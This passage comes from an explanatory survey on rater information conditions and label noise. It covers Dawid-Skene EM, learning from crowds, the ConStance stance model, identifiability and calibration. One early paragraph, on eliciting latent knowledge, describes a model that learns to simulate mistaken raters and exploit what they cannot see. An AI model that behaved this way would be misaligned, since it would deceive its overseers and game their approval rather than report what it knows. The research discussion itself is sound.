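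Including the group as a feature therefore makes the model worse at estimating how offensive posts are, but lowers its squared error on the recorded labels by 0.0036. Anyone who compared the models with and without it on those labels would keep the feature.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in data on patients' health needs. They trained two models to predict future medical costs, one using 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. The model with fewer features identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places they assumed a care programme had. They also prove that when the error in the labels is added noise that doesn't depend on the features, the model with more information does at least as well, so their result isn't a reason to remove features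 in general.

A capable model might even learn to predict what a poorly informed person would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a distinction Christiano and colleagues draw between a "direct translator", which reports what the model's internal state represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. If raters make predictable mistakes, the simulator scores better in training.

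*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) shows that perfect feedback during training doesn't rule out a simulator. If the raters are right about every training question, an honest model and a simulator give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only on later questions where the raters would be wrong. The theorem covers training methods that use only a model's behaviour. It shows that no such method can guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't establish how likely a simulator is. Rewarding a model for its raters' approval adds further problems, because the model can then exploit what the raters can't see.

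### Training the same model on different labels

*Stimulus Modality Matters* (Chou, Wu and Lee, 2024) used the CREMA-D recordings described earlier to test how what raters see and hear affects a model trained on their labels. The models took only the actor's voice as input. Their training labels came from raters who only heard the voice, raters who only saw the face, raters who did both, or all three groups pooled. The table gives macro-F1, which is the F1 score used for the stance classifiers, averaged over six emotions.

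| Training labels | Tested on voice labels | Tested on face labels | Tested on labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 0.712 | 0.563 | 0.642 |
| Face only | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| Voice and face together | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.708 |
| All labels pooled | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.709 |

The score of the model trained on voice labels drops from 0.712 to 0.642 on the same recordings when different raters supply the test labels. Most of the drop comes from the neutral category, where the model's F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.69.

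Chou and colleagues recommend voice labels for systems that only hear speech. That makes sense if the system should report how a voice sounds to a listener. If it should report what someone in the room would perceive, labels from raters who saw and heard the actor are better, even though the model never sees a face. The model trained on those labels matched them far better than the model trained on voice labels did, so the recordings must contain clues that the second model didn't learn to use.

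Pooling did little harm here. The pooled model was slightly worse than the voice-trained model on voice labels and about as good as the best model on the other two tests. It learned from about three times as many ratings, which probably made its labels less noisy. Every recording had labels from all three conditions, so the conditions couldn't create a false difference between groups of recordings, as they did for the posts in G and H. The results come from one collection of acted emotions and may not apply to ordinary conversation.

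Changing how raters work can also affect the model, even when they see the same information. Kern and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the labels from each of their five screen layouts. On test labels from all five layouts combined, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and negative examples) ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. For offensive language, the classifier trained on labels from the layout that put both questions on one screen had the lowest accuracy.

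Kern and colleagues' classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. In the emotion experiment, by contrast, it did help when training and test labels came from raters who were shown the same thing, either the voice or the face. This may be because the layouts mainly changed how willing raters were to call anything hateful, while hearing a voice instead of seeing a face changes which recordings seem angry or happy. Kern and colleagues' experiment can't test that explanation, because all their raters had the same information about the tweets.

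### Why good test scores can hide the problem

If the test labels contain the same predictable mistakes as the training labels, a model that copies the mistakes scores better than one that gets the answers right.

Suppose again that 40% of the offensive posts in H make sense only with the thread. One classifier identifies every offensive post in both groups. Another does the same in G but misses the posts in H that raters always miss. With equally large groups, their scores are:

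| | Matches the recorded labels | Matches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 87% | 100% |
| Classifier that copies the raters' misses | 95% | 92% |

The worse classifier would score higher on the usual test. Random mistakes in the test labels don't have this effect. No model can predict them, so they lower every good model's score.

Even a test set without the added mistakes may reveal little if models are scored only on which answer they rank higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 preference labels after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs, but left the test labels unchanged. Wu measured pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher) and the reward margin (the average difference between the two answers' scores).

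Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margin for a small model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for a model with two billion. Accuracy fell much less. The small model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The logistic formula for preferences explains why. If answer A's score is 1 higher than B's, raters choose A 73% of the time. Swapping a random fifth of the labels reduces this to

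0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.64

A reward model fitted to these labels gives A a lead of about 0.57. The lead has almost halved, but A is still ahead, so the accuracy score counts the pair as correct. Random swaps shrink the lead but don't reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels.

A model with stable accuracy still ranks most answers correctly. But its rankings of individual pairs can change without affecting accuracy, because newly correct pairs offset newly wrong ones. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on unaltered labels. Some of those reversals may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

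Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers from a language model. The more answers a reward model chose from, the higher the score it gave its choice. This happened even with a reward model that had half its training labels swapped, so that its scores carried no useful information about quality. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored that model's choices no higher than answers picked at random.

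Missing information rarely acts like random swaps, because it affects some comparisons much more than others. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the signal survived, but swapping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. To estimate the damage from a missing thread or document, a project would therefore need to know which comparisons it affected, as well as the share of labels it made wrong.

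## How can each information condition be treated as a noisy view of one true label?

If researchers record what each rater saw, they can estimate how each information condition distorts the true label and account for the distortion when they combine labels. Each label is then treated as a *noisy view* of the true label, distorted by the information condition. Joseph and colleagues built ConStance, a model that does this for their stance data. Its classifier predicted users' stances better than any classifier they trained on majority labels, though most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the conditions. ConStance extends two earlier models of raters' mistakes, so we start with those.

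### Estimating raters' errors without the right answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In its data, five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. One of them rated every patient three times, some weeks apart, so each patient got seven ratings. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the data.

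The model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table with the probability of each reported label for each true label. For example, one anaesthetist might rate 80% of the true 3s as 3, 15% as 2 and 5% as 4. A single accuracy figure would show only that this person mislabels a fifth of the 3s. The matrix also shows that most of those mistakes are 2s, so a 2 from this anaesthetist is weak evidence against a true label of 3.

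Let π<sub>*y*</sub> be the share of items whose true label is *y*, and let θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*r* | *y*) be the probability that rater *j* reports *r* when the true label is *y*. The probability of all the labels that one item received is then

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> π<sub>*y*</sub> Π<sub>*j*</sub> θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*r*<sub>*j*</sub> | *y*)

The product is over the raters who labelled the item, and the sum is over every possible true label. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, applies the same formula to medical tests. Each test takes the place of a rater, and its matrix shows how often it is right for people with and without the disease.

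Dawid and Skene knew neither the true labels nor the matrices, but they could estimate either one from the other. They therefore alternated between the two estimates, using a method called expectation-maximisation (EM). The expectation step (E step) applies Bayes' rule to the current matrices to calculate the probability of each true label for each item. The maximisation step (M step) then re-estimates the matrices by counting mistakes, with each possible true label weighted by its probability.

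Suppose three raters sort scans into two equally common categories. Rater A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Of 100 typical scans, all three agree on 44, A is outvoted on 12, B on 14 and C on 30. If we start by taking the majority as the truth, A appears to be right 88% of the time, B 86% and C 70%. The figure for C is much too high because C's own vote decided the majority on the 26 scans where A and B disagreed.

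The E step uses these figures to compute the probability that each majority is right. That probability is 95% when C is outvoted but only 66% when A is outvoted, because A appears to be the best rater. The M step then recounts everyone's mistakes, weighted by these probabilities, and C's estimated accuracy falls to 63%. Another round brings it to 61%. The estimates for A and B take longer to approach the right values.

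Dawid and Skene describe EM as slow but sure, but they noticed in their own data that it can stop at estimates that are not the best overall. Each round improves the fit until no small change would improve it further, even if a larger change would.

The results can also be far too confident when there is little data. The model estimated 63 separate quantities from the anaesthetists' 315 ratings. Patient 36 got four 3s and three 4s, but Dawid and Skene's estimates put the probability of category 4 at 1.00. Only one other patient got mostly 4s, so there was very little data on how the anaesthetists rate category 4 patients. Swartz and colleagues fitted the model again with six sets of mild assumptions, all of which made correct ratings more likely than mistakes. Category 3 was the most probable every time, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98.

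Researchers now use Dawid and Skene's model for AI raters too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a version in which each language model, or each prompt wording, has its own confusion matrix. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a matrix to each AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts and uses the remaining uncertainty about an item's true label to flag verdicts that may be wrong. If two prompts gave a language model different amounts of information about the item, their matrices would partly measure the effect of an information condition.

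### Training a classifier at the same time

Dawid and Skene's model looks only at the labels and ignores the items. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier that predicts the true label from the item's features. Their main example is deciding whether a suspicious area in a medical image is malignant. Let *p* be the classifier's probability that an area is malignant, let *a* be the probability of the labels it received if it is malignant, and let *b* be their probability if it is benign. The E step is then

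P(malignant | labels, features) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The classifier's prediction replaces the fixed share π<sub>*y*</sub> and affects the result much as another rater's label would. Suppose one radiologist who is right 90% of the time calls an area malignant, and five who are right 60% of the time call it benign. The first label multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The other five each divide the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or by about 7.6 in total. If the classifier gave a 50% probability of cancer, the labels raise it to 54%, even though five of the six radiologists chose benign. If the classifier gave 20%, the labels raise it to 23%.

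In the M step, Raykar and colleagues re-estimate the radiologists' error rates and retrain the classifier on the new probabilities. For classifiers that accept only definite labels, they suggest copying each item, so that eight copies labelled malignant and two labelled benign represent an 80% probability of malignancy.

They tested the method on two sets of images whose true labels were known from biopsies. The first had 2,115 areas from mammograms, with labels from five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. The second had 75 breast lesions from MRI scans, with labels from four real radiologists. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for classifiers trained in three ways.

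| | Majority labels | Raykar and colleagues' method | Biopsy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated radiologists | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Real radiologists | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.909 |

With the simulated radiologists, the method did almost as well as training on the true labels. That test was easy because the simulated labels came from the same model of rater error that the method assumes, and because the scores are for the images used in training. With the real radiologists, the method closed a little over half of the gap between majority labels and biopsy results. This result is more convincing, though 75 lesions is a small sample.

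Raykar and colleagues also tested whether estimating the true labels and training the classifier together works better than doing one after the other. With simulated radiologists, the classifier scored 0.905 when trained jointly and 0.884 when trained in a separate second step. Joint training can correct some of the raters' mistakes because it uses each item's features to help identify labels that don't fit.

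EM takes a lot of computation if the classifier is a large neural network, since every M step means training the network again. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) instead train the network and the raters' matrices together in a single run. The network predicts the true label, each rater's matrix converts that prediction into the labels the rater is likely to give, and training adjusts both to match the labels actually given. Many combinations of network and matrices fit equally well. For instance, the matrices could describe every rater as perfect while the network reproduces the raters' mistakes. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours the least accurate raters who could still explain the labels, which moves the mistakes out of the network and into the matrices.

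### Adding the information condition

A single confusion matrix per rater doesn't suit the stance experiment, because every worker labelled tweets under a mix of conditions. It would count "neutral" as a mistake both for a worker who wasn't shown the profile and for one who saw it and ignored it, although only the second was careless.

ConStance separates the two kinds of mistake by adding a hidden step between the true label and the reported one. This step is the label *s* that an ideal rater would give with only the information that the condition provides. We can call it the *condition label*. The full chain is

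features *x* → true label *y* → condition label *s* → reported label *r*

A classifier first predicts the user's stance *y* from the features. Information condition *c* then turns *y* into a condition label *s*, with probabilities γ<sub>*c*</sub>(*s* | *y*) from the condition's confusion matrix. Rater *a* turns *s* into a reported label *r*, with probabilities α<sub>*a*</sub>(*r* | *s*) from the rater's own matrix. For the debate-night tweet, *y* is "Clinton". The condition label is "neutral" for raters who see only the tweet and "Clinton" for raters who also see the profile. A careless rater in either group might report "Trump".

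ConStance assumes that a condition's matrix is the same for every tweet and that, given the true label, different conditions distort it independently. The probability that a rater gives label *r* to an item with true label *y* comes from combining the two matrices:

P(*r* | *y*, *c*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> γ<sub>*c*</sub>(*s* | *y*) α<sub>*a*</sub>(*r* | *s*)

ConStance uses one matrix for each worker and one for each condition, with the condition matrices shared by all workers. A matrix for three labels has six free numbers, since each of its three rows must add up to 1, so the model has six numbers per worker plus 36 for the six conditions. A separate matrix for every pairing of worker and condition would need 36 numbers per worker, too many to estimate when each worker labelled only 40 tweets.

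The probability of all the labels for one tweet is

Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *x*) Π<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> γ<sub>*c*</sub>(*s* | *y*) Π<sub>*a*</sub> α<sub>*a*</sub>(*r*<sub>*ca*</sub> | *s*)

where *r*<sub>*ca*</sub> is the label that rater *a* gave under condition *c*. The last product covers the three or more raters who labelled the tweet under one condition. The sum over *s* allows for every label that the condition could have suggested to them. The formula then multiplies the results for the six conditions and adds up the three possible true labels, weighted by the classifier's predictions. Multiplying these probabilities for all 562 tweets gives the likelihood, which EM tries to make as large as possible.

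### Fitting the model

In the E step, ConStance considers every possible combination of a tweet's hidden labels. With six conditions there are seven hidden labels, the true one and six condition labels, and each can be Trump, neutral or Clinton. That makes 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations per tweet. (Joseph and colleagues print the number as 7<sup>|*V*|</sup>, where |*V*| is the number of possible labels, but that would be only 343.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of each combination is

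τ(*y*, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>6</sub>) ∝ P(*y* | *x*) Π<sub>*c*</sub> [γ<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*<sub>*c*</sub> | *y*) Π<sub>*a*</sub> α<sub>*a*</sub>(*r*<sub>*ca*</sub> | *s*<sub>*c*</sub>)]

The sign ∝ means that the 2,187 results must still be divided by their total to add up to 1. The probability of each true label is then the sum of the results for the combinations that have that label.

Listing every combination is practical for six conditions but not for many more, since twenty conditions would give about ten billion combinations per tweet. The conditions don't affect one another once the true label is fixed, so a programmer can do the sums for each condition separately. This takes 54 small calculations per tweet for six conditions and 180 for twenty.

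The M step turns the probabilities into new matrices by counting, just as one would if the hidden labels were known. A tweet that is 76% likely to be by a Trump supporter adds 0.76 to the count for Trump. The updates are

γ<sub>*c*</sub>(*s* | *y*) = (expected number of tweets with true label *y* and condition label *s*) / (expected number with true label *y*)

α<sub>*a*</sub>(*r* | *s*) = (expected number of times rater *a* reported *r* when the condition label was *s*) / (expected number of labels from rater *a* when the condition label was *s*)

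The first update counts tweets within a single condition. The second counts a rater's labels across all conditions, because ConStance assumes that each rater is equally careful whatever information they see.

The M step also retrains the classifier. Joseph and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They drew ten labels for each tweet from its current probabilities and trained the classifier on those. Its features could include any useful information, even if raters had not seen it. After training, the classifier can predict a new user's stance from these features alone.

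The algorithm converged within five to seven iterations, which took three to five minutes on one computer. Joseph and colleagues also ran it on simulated data, with the same numbers of tweets, conditions and workers, to test whether it could recover matrices they had chosen. It recovered the conditions' matrices easily but had trouble with some of the workers' matrices. They attribute this to chance and the large number of workers' matrices. Each condition's matrix is estimated from at least 1,686 labels, while a worker's matrix is estimated from only 40.

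### Combining two conflicting labels

Suppose only two raters labeled a tweet. One saw only the tweet and answered "neutral", and the other also saw the user's registered party and answered "Trump". A majority vote would be tied. Suppose too that each rater reports the condition label without error. The classifier starts with a probability of 0.45 for Trump, 0.10 for neutral and 0.45 for Clinton. The table shows these multiplied by the probabilities of the two labels, which come from invented matrices.

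| True label | Starting probability | "Neutral" from the tweet alone | "Trump" with party shown | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.142 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.19 |
| Clinton | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

The user probably supports Trump. The "neutral" label does little to change that, because raters who see only the tweet often give it to supporters of either candidate. On its own, it would raise the probability that the user is neutral from 0.10 to 0.22 and leave Trump and Clinton equally likely. A "Trump" label from a rater who has seen the user's party is much stronger evidence, though in this example such raters also label 40% of neutral users as Trump supporters.

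Rater errors weaken the evidence further. If each rater reports the condition label 80% of the time and each of the other two labels 10% of the time, the final probabilities become 0.70, 0.17 and 0.13. The probability of Clinton triples because a "Trump" label might now be a rater's mistake.

### When several raters lack the same information

The condition label matters most when several raters make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose three perfect raters see only the tweet and all answer "neutral". Any perfect rater would give that answer without seeing the profile, so the second and third labels add no information. In ConStance, all three answers depend on one condition label, so the probability that the user is neutral stays at 0.22, the same as with one rater.

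A model without this step would treat the labels as three separate observations. It would multiply by 0.35³ ≈ 0.04 for Trump and Clinton and by 0.90³ ≈ 0.73 for neutral, and the probability of neutral would rise to 0.65. With ten raters it would be nearly 1, so adding labels from badly informed raters would increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

*BayesPath* (Wong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in an AI system that diagnoses cancer from microscope slides. The slides are too large to examine in full at high magnification, so a model describes one region at a time, and the system turns each description into a vote for a diagnosis. The system estimates a confusion matrix for these votes with the EM method that Dawid and Skene used for raters. It starts from another model's initial prediction for each slide and uses no slides with known diagnoses.

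The describing model often mistakes ovarian cancer for lung cancer. On ovarian slides, 41% of the votes for regions are "lung", compared with 14% on uterine slides. A "lung" vote therefore multiplies the odds of ovarian over uterine cancer by about 2.9, but majority voting can't use this evidence because the vote is for neither of them.

Regions of one slide show similar tissue, and the same model describes all of them, so its mistakes tend to repeat. If five votes of "lung" were treated as independent, they would multiply the odds of ovarian over uterine cancer by about 215. Wong and colleagues raise each vote's probability to the power of 1/5, where five is the maximum number of regions, so the five votes together multiply the odds by only 2.9. ConStance doesn't need this discount within a condition, because its condition label already links the raters who saw the same thing.

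*Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) describes another way to model mistakes that raters share. All raters share one confusion matrix, and each also has a private one. Every label comes from one of the two, with a probability that depends on the rater and the item. ConStance instead passes each label through two matrices in turn, using the project's record of what the rater saw to select the condition matrix. The 2020 model needs no such record, but its shared matrix can't distinguish mistakes caused by missing information from those caused by a confusing item.

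### How well ConStance predicted stance

Joseph and colleagues tested ConStance's classifier on the same 318 users as the classifiers they had trained on majority labels, and it used the same features and type of random forest. They also tested three reduced versions of ConStance. One used only the labels from raters who had seen the user's previous political tweets. Another used every label but treated them all as coming from one condition, and the third treated them all as coming from one rater.

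The table gives F1 and log-loss, which is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. Lower log-loss is better. A classifier that gave every label a probability of one-third would have a log-loss of 1.10.

| Training method | F1 | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels from one condition, best result on each measure | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Majority labels from all conditions pooled | 0.71 | 0.62 |
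| Rater matrices, political-tweets condition only | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Rater matrices, conditions hidden | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Condition matrices, raters hidden | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| ConStance | 0.77 | 0.57 |

ConStance's F1 was six points higher than that of the best single-condition classifier. Its log-loss was also lower, and both improvements were statistically significant. Its log-loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the correct label a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the best majority-label classifier.

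Most of this gain remained when Joseph and colleagues left the conditions out of the model. The version with only rater matrices had an F1 of 0.75 and the same log-loss as the full model. Adding the conditions therefore raised F1 by only two points, which corresponds to roughly six of the 318 users. They acknowledge that some of the differences between the full model and its reduced versions were not significant.

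The version with only condition matrices also had an F1 of 0.75, but its log-loss was worse than that of the pooled majority labels. It often ranked the candidates correctly but gave poor probabilities, perhaps because it gave careless and careful workers' labels equal weight.

The two versions may have the same F1 partly because they share three features. Both train the classifier together with the error model, use probabilities where the baselines use a single majority label, and start from probabilities that Joseph and colleagues set by hand for the three stances. Any of these could have helped, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.75 can't all be credited to knowing who the good raters were. Joseph and colleagues have published their code and offer access to the labels, so other researchers could test each feature separately.

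The experiment also gave the condition matrices less to correct than many projects would. Every tweet had labels from all six conditions, so ignoring the conditions blurred the labels of all tweets in much the same way. The conditions should matter more if raters see different information for different kinds of items, as in the earlier example of groups G and H, where raters flagged 39% and 27% of posts. Anyone who knows how many offensive posts the raters catch (90% in G and 60% in H) and how many harmless ones they flag (5%) can undo the distortion:

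G: (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40

H: (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.40

The false difference between the groups disappears. A project could estimate the rates by having raters label some posts from each group both with and without the thread. A model with only rater matrices could not make this correction if the same people had worked on both groups, because it would give each rater a single error rate for G and H.

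### What the matrices show about each condition

The matrices ConStance learned are useful in their own right because they show which mistakes each condition causes. A condition that always conveyed the true label would have 1s on the diagonal of its matrix and 0s everywhere else.

For a user whom the model took to be a Trump supporter, an ideal rater who saw only the tweet would answer "Trump" with probability of about 0.65, "neutral" with about 0.35, and "Clinton" almost never. So the missing context hid many users' stances but hardly ever reversed them. A "Trump" label from a rater who saw only the tweet therefore nearly rules out that the user supports Clinton, but a "neutral" label gives little evidence about which candidate the user supports. The matrices for the two profile conditions have the same pattern.

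Showing raters the user's registered party caused the opposite mistake. Raters who saw it often chose a candidate for users the model classified as neutral. A project that collected only these labels would overestimate the number of users who support a candidate, while one that showed raters only the tweets would underestimate it.

Joseph and colleagues got these matrices without giving the algorithm any full-information labels, though they used some to choose its settings. A project could therefore fit ConStance to a small pilot study and use the matrices to decide which conditions to collect more labels under.

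But the matrices measure each condition against the model's estimate of the truth. If a Trump supporter writes a bland tweet, raters in most conditions may label it "neutral" while raters who saw the party label it "Trump". ConStance might then infer "neutral" and count the better-informed raters as wrong. The party matrix is probably right about the direction of the error, since Joseph and colleagues' review of disputed tweets suggested the same direction. The size of the error is less certain, because the hand-set starting probabilities made truly neutral users very rare, and the estimate depends on the few tweets that the model still classified as neutral.

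## When does this method find the true label, and when does it fail?

The method can recover each condition's error rates if at least three informative conditions distort the true label independently of one another. When conditions share mistakes, the model gives their agreement too much weight and becomes overconfident, even if it fits the data perfectly. ConStance's estimates also depend on how rare Joseph and colleagues assumed neutral users to be.

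### Counting what the labels can determine

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Suppose a project collects yes-or-no labels under two information conditions, and the raters themselves make no mistakes. Each item gets one of four pairs of labels: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Their frequencies add up to 1, so only three are free. But the model has five unknowns: the share of items whose true label is yes, and two error rates for each condition (how often a true yes is labeled no, and a true no is labeled yes).

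With more unknowns than frequencies, different explanations can fit the same data. For example, suppose half the items are truly yes and each condition gives the right label 80% of the time. The two labels then match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. They would also match on 68% if the first condition were always right and the second were right 68% of the time. Both explanations predict 34% yes-yes, 34% no-no, 16% yes-no and 16% no-yes, so no amount of data can show which is correct.

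With a third condition, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns. Suppose the third condition's labels also match the first's on 68% of items. If the labels in all three conditions are right 80% of the time, the second and third conditions should match on 68% of items too. If the first condition's labels are always right and the others' are right 68% of the time, the second and third should match on only about 56% (0.68² + 0.32²).

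In this balanced example, a short formula gives the accuracy. Let *c*<sub>12</sub> be twice the match rate of conditions 1 and 2, minus 1, so that a match rate of 68% gives 0.36. If their accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, then *c*<sub>12</sub> = (2*p*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>2</sub> − 1). Combining the three pairs gives

*p*<sub>1</sub> = ½ (1 ± √(*c*<sub>12</sub> *c*<sub>13</sub> / *c*<sub>23</sub>)) = ½ (1 ± 0.6) = 0.8 or 0.2

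The second answer is the first with the names "yes" and "no" swapped. Conditions in which raters are right 20% of the time about one label would produce the same data as conditions in which they are right 80% of the time about its opposite. Researchers have to rule out one of the two answers with an assumption, for instance that raters are right more often than wrong in at least one condition.

Extra assumptions can also make up for a missing third condition. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses Hui and Walter's 1980 design, which splits the items into two groups with different shares of yes. Two sources of labels then give six free frequencies, three per group, for six unknowns. The error rates must be the same in both groups, and the estimates become unstable if the shares of yes are too similar.

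*When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, needs only one group. It assumes that we know how common each true label is, and that every rater has the same symmetric confusion matrix. In the example above, these assumptions would rule out the explanation with one perfect condition and give both conditions an accuracy of 80%. But a shared matrix is an odd assumption for information conditions, since we model them because they distort labels differently.

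### Kruskal's theorem

A unique answer requires at least as many free frequencies as unknowns, but having that many doesn't guarantee one. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes a model, studied by Goodman, with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, but varying the unknowns changes the frequencies in only 13 independent ways, so many different sets of error rates fit equally well.

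A theorem by J. Kruskal gives a proper guarantee, which Allman and colleagues extend to a range of models with hidden classes. Write each condition's confusion matrix with one row per true label. The matrix's Kruskal rank, *I*, is the largest number such that in any set of *I* rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. With three conditions and *r* possible true labels, all the error rates are identifiable, apart from swapped names, if

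*I*<sub>1</sub> + *I*<sub>2</sub> + *I*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2*r* + 2

For yes-or-no labels, the right-hand side is 6, so each matrix needs a rank of 2. A matrix has a lower rank only if its two rows are identical, meaning raters say yes equally often whether the true label is yes or no. For the three stance labels, the right-hand side is 8, and three matrices of full rank give 9. The matrix for one condition can therefore have a rank of 2, as it would if the labels given to neutral users looked like an even mix of those given to Trump and Clinton supporters.

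Almost any randomly chosen matrices satisfy the inequality. But a condition also satisfies it if its raters say yes to 52% of the items whose true label is yes and 48% of those whose true label is no, and its labels would be nearly useless in a dataset of ordinary size.

The theorem also requires that every true label occurs, that researchers know how many there are, and that the conditions' labels are independent given the true label. With six conditions, the stance experiment easily passes the count (if the raters were perfect, there would be 3<sup>6</sup> − 1 = 728 free frequencies for 38 unknowns), but it is much more doubtful that its labels are independent given the true label.

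### When conditions share mistakes

Every rater in the stance experiment saw the tweet itself, so if it was sarcastic and easy to take literally, raters in all six conditions could make the same mistake. The extra information also overlapped between conditions. The full profile included everything in the partial profile, and a user's two previous tweets could also be their two previous political tweets.

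Suppose three conditions are each right 80% of the time, yes and no are equally common, and all three labels for an item are "yes". If the conditions make mistakes independently, the probability that "yes" is correct is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%

If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels merely repeat the first, and the right figure is 80%.

The 98.5% figure assumes that the model is at least given each condition's accuracy. It would do worse if it had to estimate accuracy from the labels, because conditions that share all their mistakes always agree, so the best-fitting estimate is that they are never wrong.

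Partly shared mistakes are more realistic. Suppose all three conditions are wrong together on 10% of items, and on the other 90% each is wrong independently one time in nine. Each condition is still right on 80% of items, but any two match on 82%, so the formula above gives each an accuracy of 90%. When all three agree, the model gives their label a 99.9% probability of being correct, but it is correct only 86% of the time.

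The wrong model also predicts every frequency in this example exactly, because it has seven unknowns to fit only seven numbers. A fourth condition of the same kind would give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, but the mismatch would be slight. A model with an accuracy of 90% would predict that the four conditions split two against two on 4.7% of items, when they actually do so on 5.3%. A dataset of 562 tweets is far too small to reveal that difference.

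Overconfidence is common in real data. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) combined the labels in 39 human-labelled datasets with reference answers and measured the average gap between how confident a method was and how often it was right. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid and Skene's model, which tended to be overconfident, and 12.0 points for majority voting, which tended to be underconfident when the share of votes was used as its confidence.

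Shared mistakes may not be the only cause of the overconfidence. Too little data can also make Dawid and Skene's model overconfident, as it did for the anaesthetists' patient 36. Singer and colleagues don't separate the two causes, but they prove that the model's probabilities would be accurate if its assumptions and error rates were correct.

A project with known answers for some items can correct part of the overconfidence with temperature scaling. This method raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, with *T* chosen to fit the known answers. In the example with three conditions, *T* = 3 lowers 98.5% to 80%. Scaling reduced the gap for Dawid and Skene's model from 13.6 points to 5.9 in the 39 datasets. But it never changes which label is most probable, so it can't correct the label when shared mistakes have made a wrong one most probable.

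### When the distortion depends on the item

ConStance uses one confusion matrix per condition for all tweets. When raters see only the tweet, the model therefore gives every Trump supporter's tweet the same 35% chance of looking neutral, whether the tweet calls Clinton "crooked" or just mentions the debate. A more realistic assumption is that about 35% of these tweets look neutral to nearly everyone and the rest look neutral to nobody.

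The matrix would still be right on average, but the conditions would share mistakes. Suppose a tweet and its author's profile both reveal nothing about the author's stance, so raters answer "neutral" whether they see the tweet alone, the partial profile or the full profile. The model puts the chance of three "neutral" answers for a Trump supporter at 0.35³, or 4%. If the same tweets look neutral in all three conditions, the true chance is 35%. With the invented matrices and starting probabilities from the earlier stance example, the model would then give "neutral" a probability of 0.65 when it should be 0.22.

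ConStance's condition labels prevent this error among raters in the same condition, but nothing in the model links mistakes in different conditions.

The method can still help when its assumptions are doubtful. Hanada and Futami tested it on photographs that had each been labelled by three people, although earlier research had found that mistakes in these labels depend on the picture. They sorted the labels into animals and vehicles, and took an existing image model's probability that each photograph showed an animal. Adjusting these probabilities to match the raters' votes reduced the average gap between the two from 2.8 percentage points to 0.5, but moved the probabilities further from the dataset's original labels. When they corrected the votes first, using error rates from Dawid and Skene's model, the adjusted probabilities moved closer to the original labels. People rarely mistake an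 animal for a vehicle, so this was probably an easier test than stance would be.

### Which items get which condition

The model also assumes that, among items with the same features, an item's condition is unrelated to its true label. Joseph and colleagues met this requirement by having raters label every tweet under all six conditions.

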